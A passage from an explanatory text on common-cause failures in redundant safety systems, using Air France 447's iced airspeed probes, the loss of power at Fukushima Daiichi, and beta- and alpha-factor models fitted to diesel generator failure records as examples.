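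These margins were generous, but they applied only to conditions that engineers knew how to specify. Scientists knew little about the size and density of ice crystals above 30,000 feet, and Airbus's tests assumed a diameter of 1 millimetre. No wind tunnel could reproduce every flight condition. If a test called for 190 metres per second and the tunnel could reach only 161, engineers raised the concentration of water or ice by about 18% so that the probe received the same amount. Certification authorities accepted this method, although it could not correct for uncertainty about the real clouds.

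All three probes had passed the same tests, so any type of ice that the tests missed could affect them all. Fitting one probe of a different design might have kept it working if that design coped better with ice crystals, but this was not guaranteed, because the A330's original Goodrich probes had also had trouble with ice or water. In 2001 the French civil aviation authority, the DGAC, ordered airlines to replace those probes by the end of 2003 with a newer Goodrich model or a Thales model. Flight 447 carried the Thales model.

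### Sixteen incidents and a "major" classification

The newer probes did not end the problem. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 incidents to Airbus in which water or ice had possibly blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. Nine occurred in 2008 and three in early 2009. The stall warning sounded in six of the 16.

Certification rules sort failures by severity into minor, major, critical and catastrophic, and set an acceptable probability for each. Airbus classed a sudden drop in the indicated speeds as major. According to BEA, this classification relied on crews being trained in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots following it turn off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight director (bars on the display that show where to point the aircraft). They then set a known nose angle and thrust, which keep the aircraft at a safe speed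 without a speed reading.

Airbus concluded that the aircraft's systems had worked as designed in all 16 incidents and kept the classification. It did not have to report failures in this class to the regulator, so it could close the cases itself. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had taken over responsibility from the DGAC, learned of no new cases on these aircraft between November 2005 and September 2008. The DGAC then forwarded it a letter from the head of the airline Air Caraïbes, who had decided to replace the probes on all its A330s after two incidents, and asked whether EASA would make the change compulsory.

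At a meeting in December 2008, Airbus presented 17 cases from 2003 to 2008 and could not explain why nine had occurred in the last year. It said that recent events had provided no new information and that the fleet was still airworthy. On 30 March 2009, two months before Flight 447 crashed, EASA wrote to the DGAC that the incidents remained "major" and that the situation did not require new probes. It asked Airbus for a yearly report on the trend.

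The survival of all 16 aircraft gave the decision some basis, but it was weak evidence that a failure is safe. If each incident had the same independent chance of ending in a crash, 16 survivals in a row would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as one in six. The rise in 2008 was also a reason to expect more incidents.

The records and pilots' accounts of the 13 events BEA studied do not show any crew using the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The crews kept the aircraft level or descended, and the speeds came back. The classification depended on crews responding in a particular way, and the safe outcomes hid the fact that they were not doing so. BEA lists the failure to notice this among the factors that explain the accident.

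### Probes or pilots

Without the ice, the autopilot would presumably have stayed on, but the ice alone did not make the aircraft climb or stall. The accident also required the pilot's sustained nose-up inputs. BEA simulated roughly the first 50 seconds of the emergency and found that if the pilot had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with only small changes in height and nose angle. In the 13 other events, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents.

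Other crews also struggled when their speed probes iced, so the accident does not show that the Air France 447 pilots were unusually poor. Four of the 13 other crews did not recognise that their speeds were unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine of the events, and crews who heard it tended to think it was wrong. BEA discusses a 2003 TAM flight separately because it had no crew report. At least two of that aircraft's probes iced, and when the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them fully. The aircraft pitched violently for four minutes before it recovered.

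BEA chose its 13 comparison events because the airlines could supply recordings and crew reports, and it left out others for lack of information. The events show that pilots could survive the failure without applying the procedure, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that a crew would lose control.

Training helps to explain why so many crews reacted in similar ways. The copilots of flight 447 had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude. In that exercise all three speed readings drifted together, so the computers detected no disagreement and produced no warnings. The pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the nose angle and thrust, and Air France pilots told investigators that they knew beforehand what would happen. On flight 447, the speed readings dropped sharply at night and in turbulence, with a stream of messages.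 An altitude alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or using the airspeed procedure there.

A second pilot also adds redundancy, because each pilot can correct the other. The copilot in the left seat noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend. But the sidestick design makes it hard for one pilot to see what the other is doing, and both men were dealing with the same alarms and missing speeds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, while the stall warning was starting and stopping.

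BEA uses the phrase "common failure mode" for the safety plan as a whole. The plan assumed that the crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the failure and find the right procedure. On flight 447, losing control of the flight path also made the diagnosis harder. The icing that disabled the probes also weakened the human backup, because it surprised the crew and left them to fly a less protected aircraft by hand. Probe design and crew response were both causes, and they were connected because the plan relied on the crew to compensate for probe failure.

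### New probes and new tests

Air France had already started replacing its Thales probes with a newer Thales model. It modified the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. Airbus had recommended the newer model in 2007 as better in heavy rain and severe icing, but a revised bulletin in November 2008 no longer mentioned any improvement in icing. Thales compared the two models in a wind tunnel in February 2009 and found that the newer one did better in ice, but noted that the tunnel could not reproduce all real conditions. It is therefore uncertain whether the newer probes would have stayed clear on flight 447. Replacing all three would also still have left the aircraft with identical probes.

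Later in 2009, EASA required A330s and A340s fitted with Thales probes to carry Goodrich probes in at least two of the three positions. Mixing manufacturers adds some diversity, but its effect on voting is limited because two Goodrich probes that ice up in the same way can still outvote a correct Thales probe. The main benefits are that the Goodrich probe resists ice better and that all three probes are less likely to fail at the same moment.

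Better certification tests address the cause more directly. BEA found that most of the reported events had occurred outside the Appendix C conditions. It recommended that EASA study what high clouds contain and then change the certification criteria. US regulators added ice-crystal conditions to their rules for new aircraft designs in 2014, and EASA did so in 2015. BEA also recommended regular training in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. It asked regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which would show pilots how close they are to a stall without their having to infer it from airspeed.

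### The manslaughter rulings

The BEA investigates accidents to improve safety and does not assign blame. A criminal trial of Airbus and Air France began in 2022, and in April 2023 the court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw no indisputable causal link between those errors and the crash. Prosecutors appealed.

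On 21 May 2026, the Paris appeal court reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", as reported in DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), and fined each the maximum of €225,000. The ruling is consistent with BEA's finding that the crew's inputs contributed to the crash, because criminal responsibility can rest entirely with companies that leave pilots unprepared.

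The two courts disagreed about causation. Claims Journal reported that after the verdict, both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases.

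## The flooding of Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

Most safety systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, needed electricity, just as the autopilot and several other protections on flight 447 all needed an airspeed reading. The plant could draw power from seven grid lines, 13 emergency diesel generators, and batteries for each of its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid, and within an hour a tsunami had left only one reactor with a working generator. The fuel melted in three of the others.

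The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the plant. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running that afternoon. Units 4, 5 and 6 were shut down for inspection, and workers had moved all of Unit 4's fuel to a storage pool.

### What the reactors needed electricity for

Alternating current (AC) powers the large pumps that cool a reactor after shutdown and the seawater pumps that carry the heat away. A running plant can generate its own AC, but after a shutdown it relies on the grid or, if the grid fails, on diesel generators. Batteries supply direct current (DC) to the instruments, the controls and some valves. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the batteries were meant to last at least eight hours without AC.

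Some cooling systems did not need AC-powered pumps. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, which turn steam from the reactor back into water and return it without a pump. Units 2 and 3 had reactor core isolation cooling, the steam-driven system that supplied Unit 2 at Browns Ferry during the first hour of the fire. But operators needed DC power to control the valves on these systems.

Power reached all this equipment through switchgear, cabinets of circuit breakers that distribute current around the plant. The sources of power also depended on one another:

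- A generator needed DC to begin producing current.
- Ten of the 13 generators needed seawater to cool their engines, so they depended on electric pumps at the shore.
- The batteries needed AC to recharge.
- The grid and the generators both delivered their power through switchgear.

### Seven grid lines

The grid connection was redundant, but its seven lines had little independence. Six came from one substation, and four of those six shared a row of pylons. One line was already out of service for maintenance.

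The earthquake struck at 14:46. It damaged circuit breakers and caused arcing on the power lines, which protective equipment then disconnected. An embankment also collapsed and brought down a pylon that carried both lines to Units 5 and 6. TEPCO's *Our report on Countermeasures based on a report on records of damages* (2011) estimates that the pylon could have withstood the shaking but not the sliding soil. The seventh line, from a different substation, also failed. The IAEA concluded that the design formally met its requirement for redundant lines, although a single event could disable several of them.

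One of the 13 diesel generators was out of service for inspection. The other 12 started within about three minutes and supplied power normally.

### Eleven generators stop

The first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27, 41 minutes after the earthquake, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) by INPO, the US nuclear industry's safety organisation. A much larger wave followed about eight minutes later. TEPCO's latest official estimate had put the highest likely tsunami at 6.1 metres above the local reference sea level. The actual tsunami reached about 13 metres, and higher where it ran up the slope.

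The ground elevation was 10 metres around Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres around Units 5 and 6. The government's investigation committee reports in *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* that the water was 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around most of the buildings of Units 1 to 4, and up to about 1.5 metres deep around Units 5 and 6.

Eleven of the 12 generators stopped supplying power between about 15:36 and 15:41. Even if each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing in those few minutes, which is far too pessimistic for a machine already running, the chance of losing at least 11 would be about 1 in 840 billion billion. Coincidence therefore cannot plausibly explain the failures.

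The flood stopped the generators in several ways. TEPCO's later study, *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami*, compares when each piece of equipment failed with how far the water had to travel to reach it. The seawater pumps, 4 metres above sea level, failed first, and equipment further along the water's path generally failed later. One generator at Unit 2 probably shut down automatically because it lost its cooling water. At Unit 3, seawater may have entered an engine through its air intake.

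The table combines the IAEA's account with TEPCO's two analyses. It covers the emergency switchgear at the highest voltage, 6,900 volts.

| Unit | Equipment | Location | Did water reach it? | Usable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generators 1A, 1B | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 1 | Switchgear | Turbine building ground floor | Yes | No |
| 1 | Batteries | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
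| 2 | Generator 2A | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 2 | Generator 2B (air-cooled) | Ground floor of a shared building | No | No, switchgear flooded |
| 2 | Switchgear | Basements of both buildings | Yes | No |
| 2 | Batteries | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 3 | Generators 3A, 3B | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 3 | Switchgear | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
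| 3 | Batteries | Turbine building, between basement and ground floor | No | Yes, until they ran down |
| 4 | Generator 4A (under inspection) | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 4 | Generator 4B (air-cooled) | Ground floor of the shared building | No | No, switchgear flooded |
| 4 | Switchgear | Basements | Yes | No |
| 4 | Batteries | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 5 | Generators 5A, 5B | Turbine building basement | No | No, related equipment flooded |
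| 5 | Switchgear | Turbine building basement | Yes | No |
| 5 | Batteries | Turbine building basement | No | Yes |
| 6 | Generator 6A and a generator for one emergency pump system | Basement beside the reactor building | Related equipment only | No |
| 6 | Generator 6B (air-cooled) | Ground floor of a separate building | No | Yes |
| 6 | Switchgear | Reactor building | No | Yes |
| 6 | Batteries | Turbine building basement | No | Yes |

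### Dry generators that could not supply power

Water flooded six of the 13 generators, and another six were unusable because equipment they relied on was damaged. The clearest example is generator 2B, whose voltage dipped briefly and returned to normal when its circuit breaker opened at about 15:40. It was still running but could no longer deliver power to the reactor. At Unit 5, investigators found no water marks in the generator room, but water had entered the room next door through cable openings. That room held the switchgear and some of the generators' control panels.

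TEPCO had added the three air-cooled generators in the 1990s to improve the plant's ability to handle severe accidents. They offered some diversity, because they did not need seawater and stood on the ground floor instead of in a basement. According to the IAEA, they were air-cooled because the existing seawater system had no capacity for more engines, not to protect against flooding.

Two of the three air-cooled generators failed because their switchgear was in the flooded basement below them. At Unit 6, the switchgear for the two water-cooled generators stayed dry in the reactor building, but the generators stopped, most likely because they had lost their seawater pumps. Only generator 6B had both air cooling and dry switchgear. An IAEA team that visited the plant two months later found that 6B's air intakes had also been above the water.

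Using a different type of generator therefore removed one shared weakness but left another, the basement switchgear. Adding a fourth or fifth air-cooled generator connected to the same switchgear would not have helped. Moving the switchgear upstairs might have kept 2B and 4B usable without any new generators. The IAEA found that TEPCO had introduced different cooling methods and locations unsystematically, without a thorough common-cause failure study, which could have exposed the problem.

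Unit 6 was the newest of the six reactors, and its designers had separated its electrical equipment more widely. TEPCO did not make the same change at the older units, partly because it had judged them safe enough using risk calculations that left out tsunamis.

### How each reactor lost its cooling

Units 1 and 2 had lost both AC and DC power, so their control rooms went dark and most instruments stopped working. Both units had cooling systems that could work without AC, but the loss of DC affected these systems in opposite ways.

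At Unit 1, the isolation condensers had a circuit that detected broken pipes and closed the valves to contain a leak. When the circuit lost DC power, it behaved as though a pipe had broken. Some AC power probably lasted slightly longer, long enough for motors to close the valves. *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, describes this sequence as plausible but unconfirmed. The operators at first thought the condenser system was still working. In a simulation by TEPCO, the water level fell to the top of the fuel about three hours after the reactor shut down, and core damage began an hour later.

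At Unit 2, the valves on the steam-driven cooling system lost power before they could close, so the pump kept running for roughly three days, although nobody could control it. Unit 2 therefore had days of cooling that Unit 1 did not, because its circuits lost power in a different order.

Unit 3 still had its batteries, so its operators could run the steam-driven pumps until the early hours of 13 March, when they shut down the second of the two systems. They then struggled to get water into the reactor by other means.

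Fire engines eventually pumped water into all three reactors, but too late to save the fuel. Overheated fuel produced hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of Units 1 and 3. A third explosion damaged Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel. The Nuclear Regulation Authority concluded that hydrogen had flowed there from Unit 3 through connected ventilation pipes, so a shared system had spread the accident to another unit.

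The flooded switchgear also made recovery harder. The IAEA notes that Units 1 to 5 could not have distributed high-voltage power even if the grid had returned. Workers looked for the few undamaged panels to which they could connect portable supplies, and used car batteries to read some instruments. The emergency procedures were little help. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), a US study, reports that they did not cover a complete loss of AC and DC and assumed that operators could read the control-room instruments. (Japanese design guidance had also set aside long blackouts.)

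Unit 5 had no working generator, but by 5 am on 12 March workers had connected it to generator 6B at the adjacent Unit 6. That one generator powered equipment at both reactors, and both were in a stable cold condition by 20 March.

### Did one system fail before the water arrived?

Most investigators blame the tsunami for the loss of the generators, but a commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, questioned this for system A, one of the two power systems at Unit 1. It argued that TEPCO's times for the first two waves, 15:27 and 15:35, were not when they reached the plant. It also found it hard to see why a flood would stop system A a minute or two before system B. If system A failed before the water came, the earthquake might have damaged it, and protecting the plant from flooding would not have been enough.

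The first published evidence left room for this doubt. In May 2011, TEPCO could show from its recordings that Unit 1's generators were working normally until 15:17, but not what happened in the next 20 minutes. TEPCO later provided more data, from which the Nuclear Regulation Authority calculated that system A failed between 15:35:59 and 15:36:59, roughly when water flooded the area around the turbine building.

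The regulator also inspected the site and concluded that water had short-circuited contacts low in system A's switchgear, which opened the generator's circuit breaker. System B's switchgear was in a place that was harder to flood, and its corresponding contacts were higher up, which would explain why system A failed first.

Some experts remained unconvinced, and in 2016 a technical committee in Niigata Prefecture asked for a clearer account of how the water reached the equipment. TEPCO studied the flood paths in response to such doubts and found that workers had left a protective door open at Unit 1 when they evacuated after the earthquake. The tsunami broke through the shutter behind it, close to the switchgear, which helps explain the early failure. No aftershock coincided with the loss of power.

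TEPCO had an interest in finding that the tsunami, not the earthquake, stopped the generators, since earthquake damage would have raised questions about its other plants. But the regulator reached the same conclusion, which fits the timing across several units. The data for Unit 1 were recorded at one-minute intervals and stop at 15:36:59, so the exact sequence there is still partly inferred. Even if the Diet commission was right about system A, ten other generators stopped within the same few minutes.

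### Plants that kept some power

Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant 12 kilometres to the south, survived but came close to the same outcome. Its four reactors were all running, and it had 12 diesel generators. The tsunami there was about 9 metres high. The main buildings stood at 12 metres, but some water ran up the slope and reached them.

TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)* reports that water flooded all three generators at Daini's Unit 1. The other nine stayed dry, but six of them were unusable because water had damaged power panels and pumps elsewhere. Only three of the 12 could still run, none of them at Units 1 or 2.

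One grid line survived, however, along with most of the switchgear needed to distribute its power, so operators could read their instruments and keep water in the reactors while the seawater cooling was being repaired. Workers laid more than 9 kilometres of temporary cable in 16 hours and replaced flooded pump motors. They restored normal cooling about three days after the tsunami. *Discussion on Station Blackout* (Okamoto, 2012) treats those three days as a measure of the value of a surviving power supply.

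Onagawa, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, was hit by a tsunami of nearly 14 metres, at least as high as the one at Daiichi. The earthquake had lowered the ground by a metre, but the site was still about a metre above the water. One grid line survived there too. Water still leaked in through trenches and disabled two generators at Unit 2.

Tokai Daini, further south, lost all its grid lines, as Fukushima Daiichi had. Its owner was waterproofing the two bays that held its seawater pumps, but had finished only one when the tsunami came. Water flooded the unfinished bay and disabled one of the plant's three generators. The finished bay stayed dry, and the other two generators kept running. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of watertight barriers, because both bays were at the same plant and faced the same tsunami.

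Luck also played a part. According to TEPCO's analysis, waves from different parts of the earthquake fault arrived at Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another, but not at Daini. Neither Daini nor Onagawa could have relied on a grid line surviving. Height and watertight rooms were more dependable because they protected generators, pumps and switchgear from the same flood.

### Earlier warnings

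In 1991 a broken pipe in a turbine hall at Fukushima Daiichi caused a small flood, and seawater entered a room containing emergency power equipment. The IAEA says the incident should have revealed how vulnerable the diesel generators were to flooding, but TEPCO took no action.

In December 1999 a storm drove water into two reactors at the Blayais plant in western France. The water disabled parts of several safety systems, including one of the two trains of pumps that carry heat away. If the seal protecting the other train had also failed, the plant would have lost that function completely. The operator, EDF, then reassessed the flood risk at all 19 of its nuclear sites. It raised sea walls, fitted watertight doors and sealed openings.

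A tsunami flooded seawater pumps at India's Madras plant in 2004. TEPCO reviewed the event and decided it needed no further study, because it had caused no serious harm and had the lowest rating on the international scale. TEPCO treated the good outcome as evidence of safety, as happened with the probe icing incidents before flight 447.

The most specific warning came from TEPCO's own calculations. In 2002 a government earthquake research body proposed that a large earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, including stretches with no record of one. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake might cause a tsunami of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi's seawater intakes, and a flood reaching 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

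TEPCO had some grounds for waiting. There was no historical record of an earthquake of that size off Fukushima, and in 2007 a government disaster council had decided not to plan for one. The accepted engineering method gave an estimated tsunami height of about 6 metres. A separate trial calculation had put the annual chance of a tsunami above 10 metres between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which had developed the accepted method, to review the question, and the review was still under way in March 2011.

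This position was weak because TEPCO did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. The IAEA found that the staff who studied tsunamis had no training in nuclear systems and did not realise that a flood could cut off all power and damage the reactor cores. They debated how likely a flood above 10 metres was without knowing how much damage it would do. Watertight doors for the switchgear rooms would have been worth considering even if the estimate was probably wrong.

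### The courts and the new rules

Japan's Supreme Court has not held the state or TEPCO's former executives responsible for failing to prevent the accident. In June 2022 it ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, reasoning that a sea wall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the much larger tsunami of 2011. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the accident.

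In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal negligence charges, finding that they could not have foreseen so large a tsunami. In a civil case brought by shareholders, a Tokyo court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion, but the Tokyo High Court overturned that order in June 2025. The judges in these cases had to decide whether the warnings were strong enough to create a legal duty to act, for example by shutting the plant down. That is a stricter test than whether an engineer had good reason to move or seal the switchgear.

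Before the accident, Japan's regulator had no legal power to impose new requirements on existing plants. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced it in 2012, has that power. Its July 2013 rules require plants to have stronger tsunami protection and to keep backup equipment for a long loss of power.

At its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, for example, TEPCO fitted watertight doors and sealed the openings around pipes and cables. It also placed truck-mounted, air-cooled gas-turbine generators on higher ground with their own distribution equipment, so they do not depend on switchgear in a basement. It installed additional DC supplies on the upper floors of the reactor buildings.

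## How often backups fail together: models and reactor records

Fukushima Daiichi's generators were not independent, but they did not always fail together either, since 12 of them had started normally after the earthquake. Risk analysts need a probability of joint failure between these extremes. To estimate it, they choose a mathematical model and use operating records to set its parameters.

### A midpoint between two bounds

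The analysts behind the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400, had few records of joint failures. Where they could not estimate a joint failure directly, they set bounds on it. The lower bound was the probability for fully independent systems. The upper bound was the failure probability of the more reliable system alone, because two systems cannot both fail more often than either one does. As a central estimate, the analysts took the geometric mean of the two bounds. For two pumps that each fail one time in 100, this gives

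$$\sqrt{0.0001 \times 0.01} = 0.001$$

or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the independent figure. The bounds themselves are sound, but they are a factor of 100 apart, and there is no physical reason for the truth to lie at the midpoint. Two pumps in one room would get the same estimate as two pumps in separate buildings, unless an analyst used judgement to move one of the bounds.

The NRC asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues published *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. They supported the study's basic method of tracing how combinations of failures lead to an accident, but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, partly because its analysts could not properly quantify common-cause failures. They also blamed thin data and questionable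 statistics, and could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In response, the NRC issued a policy statement and surveyed how its own staff had been using the study.

The nuclear industry defended the results. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13, so critics and defenders agreed that the study overstated the precision of its results.

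### The beta factor

In 1975 the engineer Karl Fleming proposed a model whose main parameter analysts could estimate from failure records. It splits each train's failure probability, $Q$, into two parts. A share $\beta$ (the beta factor) comes from causes that disable every redundant train at once, and the rest is independent. For two trains, the probability that both fail is about

$$((1-\beta)Q)^2 + \beta Q$$

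The first term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers a shared cause. If each train fails one time in 100 and 5% of those failures are shared, then

$$(0.95 \times 0.01)^2 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00009 + 0.0005 = 0.00059$$

This is almost six times the 0.0001 that full independence would give. The table shows what happens as the plant adds trains.

| Trains | All fail, if fully independent | Separate failures coincide | Shared cause | All fail, with $\beta = 0.05$ |
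|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 | 0.0005 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.000000008 | 0.0005 | 0.00050 |

Each new train makes it about 100 times less likely that separate failures will coincide, but it doesn't reduce the shared term, because the same cause disables the new train too. The total therefore can't fall below 0.0005, and two trains already bring it close to that. To lower this limit, engineers have to reduce the share of failures with a common cause, for example through separation or diversity, or make every train fail less often.

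Better components make shared-cause failures less likely, but they also make the independence assumption more misleading. In the two-train example, a shared cause is between five and six times as likely as two separate failures. If each train failed only one time in 1,000 and beta stayed at 0.05, a shared cause would be about 55 times as likely as two separate failures. Both probabilities would be lower, but the probability of two separate failures would fall by much more.

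### Alpha factors for three or more trains

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every train in the group. With two trains, a shared failure can only mean losing both, but with four, a batch of bad parts might disable two and leave the others working. The alpha-factor model, which dates from 1987, has a separate parameter for each number of trains that fail. It is now one of the two main common-cause models in US nuclear risk studies. Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues (1989) wrote a guide to such methods for analysts, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

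Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, define each alpha factor as a share of failure events:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trains in the group and $n_k$ is the number of events in which exactly $k$ of them failed. Suppose plants with three pumps record 100 failure events. One pump fails in 95 of these events, two pumps fail in 4, and all three fail in 1. Then $\alpha_1 = 0.95$, $\alpha_2 = 0.04$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.01$.

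If each pump fails one time in 100 and the plants test their pumps one at a time, the chance that a shared cause disables all three is about $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. A beta factor of 0.05, which treats all five shared events as complete failures, would give 0.0005. The third pump adds more protection than the simpler model implies, because it would probably survive most of the events that disable two. The extra detail also helps with a plant that needs two of its three pumps, which would have too few after any of the five events.

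Both models assume that all the trains in a group are equally reliable. Under NRC guidance, analysts therefore generally put machines with clearly different failure rates in separate groups. The standard calculation has no term for failures shared between groups, so it treats the groups as independent unless the analyst adds one by hand.

### How an event enters the records

Idaho National Laboratory maintains the US database for the NRC, with events going back to 1980. Its staff look for common-cause failures in an industry database of equipment failures and in the incident reports that plants file with the NRC. According to Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, an event must meet four conditions:

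1. Two or more components in the same system at the same plant fail or deteriorate.
2. This happens within a short enough period to put the safety job in doubt.
3. The failures have a single shared cause, and something such as a common design or procedure exposes the other components in the group to it.
4. The cause is not a failure of equipment outside the component's defined boundary.

Coders then give each component a value between 0 (unaffected) and 1 (completely failed). They also rate how closely the failures coincided and how confident they are that the cause was shared. *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists the coding for all six US diesel generator events from 2006 to 2020. Only two were complete failures, each in a group of two diesels. In the 2009 event, an inadequate procedure kept both diesels from starting. In the 2012 event,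 both stopped running because of a fault in their internal parts.

The other four events were less clear-cut. In a 2008 event, one of five diesels failed while running, and the coders judged that the same poor maintenance had slightly degraded the other four diesels, giving each a value of 0.1. When converted to a two-diesel plant, the event counts as 0.046 of a joint failure.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, oversees the international ICDE database, which uses similar coding. A country can see other countries' data on a type of component only after submitting its own complete record for that component. NEA's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators* (2018) reports that most events came from plants' official incident reports, but that searching maintenance records found others that had otherwise been missed. Such searches take a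 lot of work, so some countries' records may well be more complete than others'.

### What the diesel records contain

The table gives Ma and Kvarfordt's values for US diesels, based on data from 2006 to 2020. The next US update will cover 2011 to 2025.

| What the diesels failed to do | Independent failures | Common-cause events | $\alpha_2$, group of two | $\alpha_3$, group of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
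| Start | 153 | 1 | 0.0083 | 0.0027 |
| Take up the load and begin running | 182 | 2 | 0.0056 | 0.0014 |
| Keep running | 182 | 3 | 0.0138 | 0.0035 |

These shares are much smaller than the 5% in the worked example, but they still matter because diesels are fairly reliable. Degonish uses a probability of 0.00222 that a given diesel fails to start, and calculates a probability of about 0.000019 that a shared cause stops both diesels in a pair. Adding the chance of two separate failures gives 0.000024, or about 1 in 41,000. That makes the pair about five times as likely to fail as it would be if the failures were fully independent, when the chance would be about 1 in 200,000. The WASH-1400 midpoint method would have given about 1 in 10,000, which is about four times too high if the modern estimate is right.

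In the larger international database, Chatri and colleagues count 394 diesel events over 7,259 group-years (one group-year is one plant's set of diesels observed for one year). Every diesel in the group failed completely in 36 of these events, or about once in 200 group-years. In another 21, at least two diesels, but not all, failed completely. The database has 2,197 events across all component types, including 173 complete failures.

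NEA gives a breakdown of causes for an earlier version of the diesel data, with 224 events from 1977 to 2012.

| Main cause | All events | Complete failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design, manufacture or construction | 98 | 5 |
| Inadequate procedures | 32 | 5 |
| Faults inside the component | 28 | 2 |
| Human actions | 25 | 6 |
| Environmental stress | 19 | 4 |
| Other maintenance problems | 12 | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 10 | 1 |

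Design and construction errors were the most common cause, but only 5% of those events disabled every diesel, compared with 19% of events caused by human actions or inadequate procedures. A plausible reason is that a weak part wears out at a different time in each engine, whereas a technician can make the same mistake on every engine in one afternoon. NEA suggests that plants consider replacing parts in redundant trains at different times. Chatri and colleagues recommend having different people test and maintain the trains.

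Cooling, fuel and other systems supporting the engine accounted for 45% of the events. Faults in instruments and controls were less common but more likely to disable a whole group. In one case, a software design error in the starting system caused a complete failure. In another, an incorrect wiring diagram led to errors that pushed the voltage of every diesel at a two-reactor site outside its proper range. Some design errors affected more than one plant, such as a badly designed cooling valve that led to repairs or modifications at 12 reactors.

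### How much depends on a single event

The US estimate for failing to start depends on one common-cause event. To make it less erratic, analysts combine the diesel record with a prior, a starting estimate drawn from many types of component. The prior has the weight of about 23 failure events, of which roughly half an event was a common-cause failure:

$$\alpha_2 = \frac{0.47 + 1}{22.9 + 154.4} \approx 0.0083$$

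If the coders had decided that the two diesels failed for unrelated reasons, the result would have been about 0.0026. A second common-cause event would have raised it to about 0.014. Ma and Kvarfordt's 90% range runs from 0.0009 to 0.022.

Such coding decisions can be close. NEA notes that experts first coded one of its 23 complete diesel failures as a single event, but later judged it to be two events at two reactors, each with one failed diesel and one working. Recoding one event makes little difference in a set of 23, but it would greatly change an estimate based on that event alone.

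The evidence is even thinner for larger groups. The one US failure to start occurred at a plant with two diesels, so analysts have to guess what would have happened to a third. They assume a 50% chance that it would have failed too, so they count the event as half a double failure and half a triple failure. For a group of eight diesels, the same event counts as 1/64 of a complete failure. Analysts used 85% instead of 50% until 2003, when they decided it was very conservative.

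The estimated probability of joint failure also depends on the testing schedule. Plants usually test diesels one at a time, and if one fails, they check the others. This gives them twice as many chances to find a defect that affects both diesels in a pair as testing the two together would. The same number of recorded events therefore implies a lower probability of joint failure on any one occasion. Degonish calculates about 0.000019 for this schedule, but 0.000032 if the recorded failures came from tests of both diesels together. The US data do not usually show which schedule a plant used, but the international database does.

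### Pooling plants, years and causes

Because joint failures are rare, analysts have to combine data from plants that may differ in important ways. Chatri and colleagues found statistically significant differences between groups in some of the international data. Designs, maintenance and regulation vary between countries, and one may require plants to report minor defects that another ignores. In trial calculations for diesels and pumps, the analysts had to discard data that did not apply. Their estimates were still close to other published values, which is some reassurance, although those values may be based partly on the same events.

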